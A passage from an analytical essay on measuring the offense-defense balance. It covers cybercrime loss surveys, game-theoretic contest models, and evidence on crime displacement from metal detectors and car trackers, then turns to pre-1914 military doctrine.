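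Mandatory reports and surveys also cover different victims. A ten-person company will rarely fall under any of these laws, but may well appear in a random survey. Mandatory reports are more likely to capture the few enormous losses at big companies, which a survey of a couple of thousand businesses will usually miss.

### A few answers worth billions

Those few enormous losses make the total cost of cybercrime very hard to estimate. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) show that one respondent can greatly change the estimate. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

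A few answers can largely determine a survey's estimate of losses. In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two of about 5,000 responses, one because it didn't describe identity theft and the other because it didn't match the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses of $15.6 billion. Slides by Florêncio and Herley also list a 2003 estimate of $367 million based on three victims.

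Errors in a survey of losses push the total up, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate. In an election poll, by contrast, a mistaken answer counts for only one vote, and mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel. Checking for outliers doesn't fully solve the problem, because some people really do lose $50,000 and the survey needs to include them.

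Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean loss with the median. In one set of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575. If losses follow a power law, a standard curve for very unequal quantities such as wealth, a gap that large implies that the top 1 percent of victims account for 78 percent of the losses. (This comes from fitting the curve, not from adding up the complaints.)

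Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey. Suppose 2 percent of people are victims, and half of them respond, but only a tenth of everyone else does. Then about 9 percent of respondents will be victims, and the survey will overstate the number of victims more than fourfold. So even with underreporting, a published loss figure isn't necessarily too low.

The UK government stopped publishing mean costs in its 2025/2026 survey because a few large losses made them unreliable. It now reports that the median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, with a quarter of affected businesses putting it above £200 and 5 percent above £4,000. These figures are much harder for one respondent to distort, but an assessor can't use them to calculate expected loss. That requires the mean, and businesses in the top 5 percent probably lose most of the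 money.

One remedy is to seek out the victims with the largest losses. For a survey of American wealth, researchers questioned 3,824 households chosen at random and another 438 from much richer groups. An assessor of cybercrime could likewise add a separate sample of large companies, and check their answers against insurance claims.

Even the simple percentages can be less precise than they look. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found that the UK survey doesn't present its uncertainty clearly enough, and recommended stating the margin of error plainly. For example, the fall in ransomware from 3 percent of businesses to 1 percent could be a decline of about 40 to 86 percent because of rounding alone, before allowing for sampling error.

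### More victims, less ransom

Cyentia, a research company, compiles data on incidents that become known. According to Healey and Jain, it found that companies report 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as they did in 2008. (Elsewhere in the article, they call this a 650 percent increase, which would be 7.5 times as many.) A typical firm has become 3.7 times as likely to have an incident. The median loss per incident is 15 times higher, or nearly 8 times higher relative to the firm's revenue.

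Dividing by the number of firms or by revenue makes these increases smaller, as Jardine would expect, but doesn't reverse them. New disclosure laws and better detection probably explain some of the rise in incidents. But companies with revenue above $1 billion are a third less likely to have an incident than in 2008, while small businesses are twice as likely. Disclosure and detection are less likely to explain this difference. Disclosure rules are generally stricter for big companies, so if anything their recorded risk should have risen faster.

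Cyentia's figures are hard to reconcile. If small firms are twice as likely to have an incident as before and the biggest firms are less likely, a typical firm can be 3.7 times as likely only if mid-sized firms have done much worse, or if Cyentia calculated the figures in different ways. An assessor should find out which explanation is right before using any of the figures as a baseline.

Ransomware shows why an assessor shouldn't rely on one measure of success. Ransomware groups took in 35 percent less in 2024 than in 2023, even though the number of victims was at or near a record, according to data Healey and Jain cite from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis attributes the drop to police action and victims' growing refusal to pay.

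Suppose 1,000 companies fall victim in one year and half of them pay $1 million each, for a total of $500 million. The next year there are 1,100 victims but only 30 percent pay, so the gangs collect $330 million. If each attack also costs its victim $2 million in lost business, the victims' total losses rise slightly, from $2.5 billion to $2.53 billion, even though the gangs' income falls by about a third. The fall in income may still matter for later years, since it gives gangs less reason to attack.

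Victim counts can also be misleading, because many come from websites where gangs name companies that haven't paid. In the example, that count would rise from 500 to 770, or by 54 percent, when the actual number of victims rose by 10 percent.

The UK survey offers only a weak check on what happened in 2025. Of the 1,026 businesses that had identified any breach or attack, 3 percent (about 30) had faced ransomware and 2 percent (about 20) said that money was paid as a ransom. These figures do not reliably show that most ransomware victims still pay, because the counts are small and some of the ransoms may have followed other kinds of attack.

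### When nothing has happened

For the rarest attacks, there may be no successes to count. An assessor can still work out how high the rate could be. If the chance of an event in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

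For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Suppose 100 hospitals install a new backup system, and none of them permanently loses its records in the next three years. That is 300 hospital-years without a loss, so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent a year. If the rate without the system was 0.5 percent a year, the hospitals would have expected only 1.5 losses without it, and would have had about a 22 percent chance of none. Ruling out the old rate at the same confidence level would take 600 hospital-years without a loss.

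The rule also assumes the trials are independent. If the main danger is a worm that would hit every hospital at once, the assessor has observed only three trials, one for each year. With so few trials, the approximation fails, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent a year.

Dan Geer, a security researcher, raised a related objection to Jardine in a column for USENIX (2015). He agreed that rates are better than counts, but argued that past rates are a poor guide to the worst cyberattacks, because a few extreme events can outweigh everything before them. His example is Nimda, which the statistics count as one virus. It spread in September 2001 by five methods and left a way back into each computer it infected. An older virus that made modems repeatedly dial 911, the US emergency number, was still available online. Geer thinks that if anyone had sent it through the openings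 Nimda left, emergency lines could have gone down across the country overnight.

Geer is right that each day without a major attack doesn't make one less likely. But a long quiet period should lower our estimate of the danger somewhat, if conditions stay roughly the same. Thirty quiet years would bring the upper limit on the yearly chance of a major attack down to about 10 percent. Geer's stronger point is that conditions don't stay the same, since computers depend on each other more every year.

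### What war deaths can't show

Deaths in war are the longest record anyone has used to judge the offense-defense balance. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that the share of the world's population killed in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. He adds that computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. He concludes that people who expect AI to upset the balance need to explain why it would be different.

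His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that helps attack more than defense, or the reverse, may not change who wins.

A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths don't measure the balance. The balance is specific to a pair of opponents, usually fighting over particular territory. A shift in the balance could also either raise or lower deaths. In theory, easier attacks cause more wars, but easier defense can make wars longer, as in the First World War, so opposite shifts could produce the same number of deaths.

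The reply also notes that the worst wars have become deadlier. Years with more than 100 war deaths per 100,000 people worldwide don't appear in the data before 1600, but have occurred several times a century since. A commenter answers that this may be because deaths are divided by the world's population. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the local population but hardly affected the world rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. A war that kills 4.5 percent of a country with 1 percent of the world's people adds only 45 deaths per 100,000 worldwide, even if all the deaths occur in one year.

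The objection that deaths don't measure the balance between attackers and defenders seems to refute the title of Tabarrok's essay. Ben Stewart, commenting on the essay, gives castles, cannons and machine guns as examples of technologies that favored one side without necessarily changing how many people died in wars. Tabarrok's data do support the weaker claim that new weapons haven't steadily raised or lowered the world's death rate from war. But his explanation for this doesn't cover every attacker because, as other commenters point out, someone who releases a virus to kill as many people as possible has nothing to defend.

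## Allowing for attackers and defenders who adapt

Attackers and defenders change their behavior when a new technology arrives, so its effect in the first month may not last. A snapshot measure describes the contest while both sides still behave as they did before the technology arrived. An adaptive equilibrium is the state in which neither side can gain by changing its behavior again. The advantage at equilibrium can match the snapshot measure or differ greatly from it.

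### One contest measured twice

With a term for how much each side's money achieves, the simplest contest success function becomes

p = aA / (aA + dD)

A and D are what the attacker and the defender spend, and a and d are how effective each dollar is. Suppose a thief wants to steal $1 million from a bank. The thief and the bank start out equally effective (a = d = 1), each spends $250,000, and the thief succeeds half the time. Then a new technology doubles d. In the snapshot, where neither side changes its spending, the thief's chance falls to 1 / (1 + 2), or one third.

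To find the equilibrium, measure all the money as a fraction of the $1 million prize. The thief wants p − A to be as large as possible, and the bank wants p + D to be as small as possible. Each side keeps spending until one more dollar would gain it exactly one dollar. Differentiating gives the two conditions:

thief: adD / (aA + dD)² = 1

bank: adA / (aA + dD)² = 1

Both can hold only if A = D. Substituting A for D gives

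p = a / (a + d)

A = D = ad / (a + d)²

The technology lowers the thief's chance of success from 1/2 to 1/3 and each side's spending from 1/4 to 2/9 of the prize.

| | Before | Snapshot | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's chance of success | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Bank's expected loss to theft | $500,000 | $333,000 | $333,000 |
| Bank's spending on defense | $250,000 | $250,000 | $222,000 |
| Bank's total cost | $750,000 | $583,000 | $556,000 |

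The snapshot gets the success rate right, because both sides cut their spending by the same proportion. But it leaves out the $28,000 that the bank saves on defense. (Unequal stakes don't change this. A thief who values the prize at half of what the bank would lose spends half as much as the bank, both before and after.)

A more effective defense can also raise both sides' spending. In equilibrium each side spends p × (1 − p) of the prize, which is highest when the contest is even. If the thief starts out four times as effective as the bank, he succeeds 80 percent of the time and each side spends $160,000. Doubling the bank's effectiveness cuts his chance to 67 percent, which again matches the snapshot. But because the contest is now closer, each side's spending rises to $222,000. The bank's total cost therefore falls by $71,000, compared with the snapshot estimate of $133,000.

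### When the snapshot gets the success rate wrong

The first complication is that the thief can switch targets. Suppose a second bank across the street has the same money and the old defenses. The thief attacks one bank a year and used to choose between them by tossing a coin. Once the first bank has the technology, his chance of success is one third there and one half at the second. If he kept tossing the coin, he would succeed 42 percent of the time. Instead he attacks the second bank every year and succeeds half the time, as before. The first bank is no longer robbed, and the second is robbed twice as often. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for this kind of switch to another target or method.

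Attackers may also quit. In the model with one bank and equal effectiveness at the start, the thief's expected profit is $250,000 before the technology and $111,000 after it. If he could make $150,000 doing something else, he gives up robbery, and the bank's losses fall to zero instead of by a third. (The bank can't then drop its defenses, or he'll be back.)

A technology can also attract new attackers, by the same arithmetic. Suppose learning to rob a bank costs $300,000 and the profit from robbing it would be $250,000, so nobody tries. A technology then doubles the bank's effectiveness but also cuts the cost of learning to $100,000. Robbery now brings in $11,000 more than it costs to learn, and a bank that had never faced a robbery attempt faces a thief who succeeds one time in three. Nobody could have predicted this from a snapshot of past attempts, because there weren't any.

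Finally, defenders may respond to the technology by spending less on defense. If the bank halves its spending to $125,000, the thief's best response is to go on spending $250,000, and he succeeds half the time again. An assessor who counted robberies would conclude that the technology had done nothing. The bank is still $125,000 better off than before, so the cut may be reasonable. But if part of the loss falls on customers, the bank has an incentive to cut its spending too much.

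### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airports in the US and elsewhere introduced metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. That result does not show what would-be hijackers did instead.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to study how policies such as airport metal detectors affected different kinds of attack. They predicted the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased.

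The University of Alabama account describes the substitution as one for one, with no change in the total number of incidents. Total harm may even have risen, because *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that the terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which had more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s.

The evidence that hijackings fell is convincing, but the estimate of how many other attacks replaced them is less so. Enders and Sandler had only one starting date and no comparable countries without detectors. Some of the kidnappers may never have considered hijacking a plane. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, which may explain part of the fall. Public Safety Canada, summarizing a systematic review of counterterrorism research, reports an almost complete absence of high-quality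 evaluations. It concludes that metal detectors reduce hijackings and that there "may" be displacement.

Hijackers also found ways around the detectors. Hijackings picked up again between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers carried plastic guns. Others, on flights along the US East Coast, threatened to set fire to bottles of supposedly flammable liquid unless the pilot took them to Cuba. An assessment that ended in 1976 would have caught the switch to kidnapping but missed these workarounds. (AI defenses that researchers tested only on fixed attacks have often looked stronger than they were.)

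Displacement can be very local. The United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite evidence that attacks on embassy grounds then fell, while attacks on American diplomats elsewhere rose. Counting only attacks on embassy grounds would have overstated the policy's benefit.

### Hidden trackers in cars

Some defenses protect people who don't have them. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police can switch on if the car is stolen. Nothing on the outside of the car reveals the device, so it makes stealing cars in general riskier without making that particular car less likely to be stolen. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60 percent of all stolen cars, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997).

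*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) covers 57 large US cities between 1981 and 1994. Lojack, a hidden car tracker, reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and other places later, so Ayres and Levitt could compare cities that had it with cities that didn't yet. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one car theft a year. Car theft fell less in the rest of the state, and other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves don't seem to have simply moved to the suburbs or switched to other crimes.

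Only about 2 percent of cars had trackers, but these could prevent many thefts because workshops that strip stolen cars for parts handle a lot of them. At that rate, a workshop that takes in 100 stolen cars a year has an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, which leads the police to the workshop. NBER reports that Lojack led to the breakup of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone.

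The owner of the tracker and the insurer get less than 10 percent of the total benefit, and everyone else who parks nearby gets the rest. Sales are therefore a poor guide to how much a hidden defense is worth. Ayres and Levitt estimate that the social benefit of one more tracker is fifteen times its cost, so people were buying far too few.

### The same tracker when thieves know where it is

In Mexico the same device worked differently, because thieves knew which cars had it. Ford installed Lojack in every new car of certain models in some states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that these cars' risk of theft fell by 48 percent. But thefts of the same models rose in states without Lojack, offsetting 18 percent of the reduction.

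If thieves had been stealing 1,000 of the protected cars a year, they would now steal 520. About 86 of the 480 avoided thefts would happen in other states instead, for a net reduction of 394. This displacement offset 18 percent of the benefit and harmed car owners in those states. Thefts of other models may also have risen, and the 18 percent doesn't include those.

An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), estimated that most of the prevented thefts were displaced to cars without the device in neighboring states. The two estimates may not cover the same set of cars, but the gap between "most" and 18 percent is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single estimate of displacement.

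The difference between the two countries comes from what a thief can learn before choosing a car. If he can see which cars are protected, he can steal an unprotected one instead, so each protected car makes the others a little more attractive. If he can't tell, every car carries the same small risk of having a tracker, and he can reduce that risk only by stealing fewer cars. A visible lock is therefore worth more to its owner than to the neighborhood, while the reverse is true of a hidden tracker.

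Computer networks have both visible and hidden defenses. An attacker can scan the internet for unpatched servers and skip the patched ones, much as a burglar skips a house with good locks. A decoy file that raises an alarm when someone opens it works more like a hidden tracker, since an intruder doesn't know which networks contain one.

### Immobilizers and older cars

An engine immobilizer prevents a car from starting without its key, so a thief can't hot-wire it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. The rule depended on when a car was built, not on how likely thieves were to steal it, so *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) could compare cars from before and after the change.

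Comparing old and new cars would exaggerate the benefit of immobilizers if thieves switched from new cars to old ones. Suppose thieves steal 100 new cars and 100 old ones a year. Immobilizers cut thefts of new cars to 40, but some of the thieves turn to old cars, where thefts rise to 130. New cars now have 69 percent fewer thefts than old ones, but total thefts have fallen only 15 percent, from 200 to 170.

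After allowing for displacement to cars without the device, van Ours and Vollaard estimate that immobilizers reduced car theft by 40 percent. Preventing one theft required 34 immobilizers at €50 each, or €1,700. (That must be over the life of the cars, since a group of 34 Dutch cars suffered only about one theft every six years in 1995.)

Thieves couldn't see an immobilizer from the street, but they could guess whether a car had one from how new it looked or from its license plate, which in the Netherlands reveals the car's age. They moved to older cars, as the Mexican results would suggest. In their 2013 draft, *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard describe this displacement as substantial for the first ten years. They found no evidence of a shift to related crimes such as motorcycle theft.

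Displacement to older cars should shrink as those cars are scrapped, which takes about 25 years for almost the whole fleet. But after only about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, so it was of little use to teenagers looking for a joyride. The 40 percent is an average over a period when the error from displacement was shrinking and a new error, from thieves bypassing the device, was starting, so it would be risky to extend it to later years.

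### When both sides can do more

A technology may also make both sides more effective at once. That makes no difference in the contest formula, but in two models by Garfinkel and Dafoe it helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One model concerns software flaws. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and each searches at random, without regard to where the other is looking. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found, so the expected number of usable flaws is

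usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, they will probably have only one in common, which leaves the attacker with nine of its 10. If each side finds 90, the defender will probably have found all but nine of the flaws the attacker found. The attacker is left with the most flaws when each side finds somewhere between 10 and 90. The last column of the table shows the results if the defender patches only half of the flaws it finds.

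| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if the defender patches all it finds | Usable if it patches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, the advantage never returns to the defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but organizations take weeks or months to patch. A better search tool may therefore keep helping attackers until patching also improves.

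The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers write flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders never get near the bottom of the table. The assumption that the two sides search independently favors the attacker. If both use similar tools and find the same flaws, a defender who searches as hard as the attacker leaves no flaws for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect highly optimized tools to overlap more than human searchers do, so they consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

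Their other model describes an invasion across a front with ten sectors. The attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through in a sector, and at most 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight in each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly. If each side has 10,000 soldiers, the defender has 1,000 in each sector. The attacker sends all 10,000 to one sector, loses 2,000, and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 on each side, the attacker can send 10,000 to each of two sectors, and 12,000 get through.

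But only 10,000 attackers can fit in a sector. With 40,000 on each side, the attacker can fill four sectors, but each has 4,000 defenders, and only 8,000 attackers get through across all four. With 50,000 on each side, nobody gets through, because 10,000 attackers can't overcome the 5,000 defenders now in each sector. The gaps in the line that help the attacker when both forces are small have closed by then.

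The calculation leaves out reinforcements and assumes every sector is equally hard to defend and losses are proportional to the size of the opposing force. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing such assumptions in reasonable ways doesn't remove the basic mechanism.

They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of a point defeats an attack there.
- A defender who spends enough can fully cover every point.
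- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can get well ahead of the defender at one point or more.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

Defending a ship against missiles probably fails the second condition. However many interceptors the ship fires, they can't form a solid wall, partly because they would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops a missile 80 percent of the time and the ship fires one at each missile, ten missiles produce two hits on average and 100 produce 20, so hits keep rising as both sides add weapons. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

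So a test of a new tool at today's level of effort can show it favoring one side when in the long run it will favor the other. It matters whether the defender is close to covering everything.

### Whether responses restore the balance

Tabarrok, who used war deaths to argue that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, also has a theory of why. He compares fears about new weapons to the fear that the world would run out of oil. People who predicted collapse extended the trend in oil prices without accounting for buyers switching to substitutes. The price of oil is an upper limit on what its loss would cost, because anyone with a cheaper substitute will use it.

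Tabarrok applies this to weapons. Suppose $10,000 of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the ships it saves, and the more the drones threaten, the more it can afford to spend. Accurate rifles made it far easier to shoot a president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

This is a good objection to forecasts that let only one side improve. It applies equally to forecasts about defensive technologies, because attackers will also work to find a way around a new defense if the prize is large enough, as hijackers and car thieves both did. But car thieves only partly offset the effect of immobilizers, since Dutch car theft was 40 percent lower over more than a decade, even after thieves had switched to older cars.

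The theory also doesn't guarantee that a cheap countermeasure exists. If the best defense costs $9 billion per carrier, the navy may well buy it and be almost as badly off as if it had lost the ship. Attacks would then succeed about as often as before, which is a reason to measure spending too. And the people who could pay for a defense may receive little of the benefit. Buyers of Lojack received less than a tenth of its benefit, so people may not buy a defense even when it is worth far more than it costs.

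Adjustment also takes time. Suppose a new weapon raises a country's losses from $10 million to $50 million a year, and they stay there for three years before defenders bring them back down. The balance is the same at the end as at the start, but the country has lost an extra $120 million. Similarly, the presidential car got an armored roof only after a man with a rifle killed President Kennedy in 1963 while he was riding in it with the top open.

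Tabarrok's reasoning works best for repeated, moderate losses, where defenders can learn from the first few. Some losses are so severe that no defenders are left to adapt, or adapting no longer helps. If a new weapon creates a 2 percent chance each year of an irreversible catastrophe, waiting three years for a defense carries a risk of almost 6 percent. For a pandemic that an attacker releases once, the equilibrium matters much less than how far the world is from it when the attack comes.

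### What to measure after deployment, and for how long

An assessor should list the likely responses before a technology goes into use and collect data on each from the start. For the hospital patching software described earlier, the list might look like this.

| Possible response | What to record |
|---|---|
| Gangs choose other victims | Attacks on the hospitals still waiting for the software, and on clinics outside the trial |
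| Gangs change methods | Break-ins through stolen passwords and deceptive email, as well as through software flaws |
| Gangs quit, or new ones start | The number of active groups and the attempts each makes |
| Hospitals relax | Security budgets, staff and other precautions in both halves of the trial |
| Gangs learn to beat the software | Success rate of a red team that knows about the software and has time to plan around it |

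The waiting hospitals are the obvious comparison group, but displaced attacks are also most likely to hit them, so a second group in another country or industry would help. The draft study found more thefts in Mexican states near those with Lojack and no significant change in distant ones. If attacks rise at the waiting hospitals but not in the distant group, displacement is the likely reason, and the assessor should subtract the extra attacks from the benefit.

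How long to keep measuring depends on how quickly attackers can respond. Sellers of fake Twitter accounts had partly recovered two weeks after a purge. Hijackers took about five years to get past metal detectors in any numbers, and car thieves took about ten to beat the immobilizer. Stopping early can also make a policy look worse than it is. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorist attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months but returned to their earlier average within about a year.

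In the hospital trial, if gangs switch to other victims, the monthly figures should show it fairly soon, because a gang needs no new skills to pick a different hospital. Learning to defeat the software could take much longer than the trial's two years, so the ministry should repeat the red-team test every year for as long as hospitals use the software. From January 2029 all 200 hospitals will have it, leaving only the distant group for comparison. The ministry therefore needs to start collecting that group's data before the trial begins.

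## Checking judgment against a past error: machine guns and railways before 1914

European armies had decades of evidence about rapid-fire weapons and railways before the First World War, and they still planned to win it by attacking. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, finds that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, while new technology was giving defenders a large and growing advantage. By the end of 1914, trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea. An assessor can use the prewar years as a practice case, provided they use only evidence available at the time.

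### What the general staffs had seen

Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and in 1870 German armies captured the French emperor and one of his two main armies in about six weeks. Railways helped both times. Prussia had five lines carrying troops to the Austrian border, while Austria depended mainly on one. In 1870 the French army was still organizing when the German invasion began. Staff officers concluded that the side that mobilized faster could win before the other was ready. According to History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, the French also decided that they had lost because they were too defensive.

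But the war of 1870 had also shown that rifle fire could inflict heavy losses on infantry in the open. At Saint-Privat, the Prussian Guard lost about 8,000 men attacking up a bare slope. The Guard took the village that evening, after German guns had wrecked it and Saxon troops had come around the flank. An officer could cite the battle as evidence for attack or for defense.

The Boer War of 1899 to 1902 was just as ambiguous. The British lost about 1,500 men on Spion Kop, a hill too rocky for proper trenches, while the Boers dug in at Paardeberg lost only 179. Their trenches protected them, but they still had to surrender.

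Japan beat Russia in 1904 and 1905, largely by attacking. A British artillery captain, E. Nash, wrote in 1906 that the offensive had always succeeded in the war. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart later cited the same war as proof that frontal attacks were hopeless. Nash counted victories but not casualties. Japan needed five months to take Port Arthur and had nearly 60,000 men killed or wounded there. At Liaoyang and Mukden, the Russians retreated partly because Japanese troops threatened to get around their flanks, so neither battle was a good guide to attacking a line that has no flanks.

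The German army studied this war closely. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) reports that Japan's victory, despite immense losses, seemed to the Germans to confirm their belief in attacking. They did not ignore firepower, since they also gave their field army much more heavy artillery to deal with strong defensive positions.

### What rapid fire does to an advance

Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918, had once argued that better firearms were bound to favor the attacker. Van Evera reproduces his arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000.

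The surplus is the wrong quantity to use, because the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders in both cases. In Lanchester's equations, making both sides ten times as effective ends the battle in a tenth of the time but doesn't change the outcome.

Foch also left out the ground that the attackers have to cross. Suppose they need five minutes for the last stretch and can't shoot while they run, and one in 100 of the defenders' shots hits someone. At one shot a minute, the 1,000 defenders hit about 50 of the 2,000 attackers before they arrive. At ten shots a minute, they hit about 500. Faster fire helps the side that is lying still because the attackers still need five minutes to cross.

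One machine gun crew could fire as many bullets as several dozen riflemen. Attackers could use machine guns too, but the standard models of 1914 were so heavy that several men had to drag each one forward under fire. Quick-firing field guns absorbed their own recoil, so the crew didn't have to aim again after every shot. These guns were deadly to men in the open but much less so to men in trenches. Four months of Boer shelling at Ladysmith killed or wounded no more than 250 people.

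Artillery could still help an attack by forcing defenders to take cover, which is how several British officers expected to solve the problem. But the guns had to stop firing at a trench before the attacking infantry reached it, and the defenders could use the interval to get back to their weapons.

### Railways and the Marne

Railways brought both armies to the border sooner. Once the attackers had crossed it, railways mostly helped the defenders, who still had working lines behind them. The attackers had to walk from the last station they had captured and repaired.

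Suppose a defending corps needs 120 trains to reach a threatened point 300 kilometers away. The line can take 40 trains a day and the journey lasts half a day, so the whole corps arrives in three and a half days. If the attackers have to march 150 kilometers from their railhead at 25 kilometers a day, they arrive after six days and find the corps waiting. If their railhead is only 50 kilometers away, they arrive after two days, when half the corps is still missing. (These are invented round numbers, but every general staff had its own versions of them.)

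Something like this happened in August and September 1914, when the German right wing marched through Belgium into northern France, where retreating troops had damaged the railways. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, moved troops by train from his eastern flank to the Paris area, and they became part of a new army on the Germans' exposed side. When the German First Army turned to face this new army, a gap opened between the First Army and the German army beside it, and British and French troops advanced into it. The Germans retreated from the Marne to the Aisne and dug in.

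1914-1918-online attributes the failure of the German offensive to poor communication, too few divisions and exhausted troops. We should expect the last two in an army that has marched for weeks toward an enemy who can move by train. The result still surprised people who were there. The British officer Edward Spears recalled (in *The War of the Future*) that the Allies expected to reach the Rhine soon, until the German line suddenly stopped moving.

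The French saved themselves at the Marne by attacking, so it matters whether an assessor is judging the fighting or the war as a whole. The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi had accepted that defense was the stronger form of fighting, but thought offense far superior in the conduct of a whole war. The railway calculation gives a reason to doubt his claim about whole wars, at least for an invasion of a country with as many railways as France.

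Some German planners may have understood this. Terence Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* claims that Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff until 1906, meant to use Germany's railways to counterattack one invader and then the other. 1914-1918-online takes the usual view that Schlieffen planned to destroy the French army within about forty days, and notes that much of the research community rejected Zuber's interpretation.

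### Bloch's forecast

Ivan (or Jan) Bloch, a Warsaw banker, spent eight years studying what a war between the great powers would be like. In an interview that opens the 1899 English edition of his work, he predicted that everybody would dig in (Bloch, in *Is War Now Impossible?*). After some terrible slaughter, neither army would be able to deliver a decisive attack, and the war would drag on until hunger and bankruptcy ended it.

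Few forecasts of a war have turned out so well, but Bloch's numbers were much worse than his conclusions. He gave an estimate that French artillery was at least 116 times as deadly as in 1870, but shortly afterward said that a battery was 12 to 15 times as potent. To show what modern bullets could do, he cited soldiers who had fired ten shots into a packed crowd of miners at 30 to 80 paces and hit at least 32 people. The same shots would have hit far fewer infantrymen advancing in loose order half a mile away.

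He also said that attackers would need to outnumber defenders by at least eight to one, and that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed the last 300 yards. If those 100 men could hit 336 attackers regardless of how many came, 464 of 800 would reach the trench. That makes eight to one a reasonable margin for a charge across open ground, but the calculation leaves out the attackers' artillery. Eight to one is far too high as a general rule, since attackers won more than half of the Dupuy Institute's twentieth-century engagements fought at roughly even numbers.

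Bloch was most obviously wrong in saying that war had become impossible, by which he meant impossible without national suicide. Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary did suffer revolution or collapse, but he had expected the winners' societies to break up too. He thought commanders would no longer want to attack after one or two massacres, but they kept attacking for four years. He dismissed his interviewer's worry that armies would run out of ammunition, but the main armies were short of shells within months of the war starting. History Today adds that he failed to foresee indirect fire, in which heavy guns hit targets that their crews can't see.

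The slaughter at the start of the war came as he had predicted. Historians often put the number of French soldiers killed on August 22, 1914, alone at about 27,000. That figure doesn't measure the advantage of defense, because it also reflects how the two armies fought. Many of those men died in the Ardennes, where French and German columns collided while both were advancing. Weapons and Warfare's *Strategy and Tactics* credits the German success there to the troops of one army, and describes a German doctrine of winning the exchange of fire before attacking.

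Bloch was not alone in expecting a long war, though his success can make his contemporaries look more foolish than they were. The German writers Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume both expected one, as did Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, who led the German General Staff in 1914. History Today nevertheless quotes the historian Correlli Barnett as saying that only Bloch had predicted a long war of attrition.

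### Why armies planned to attack

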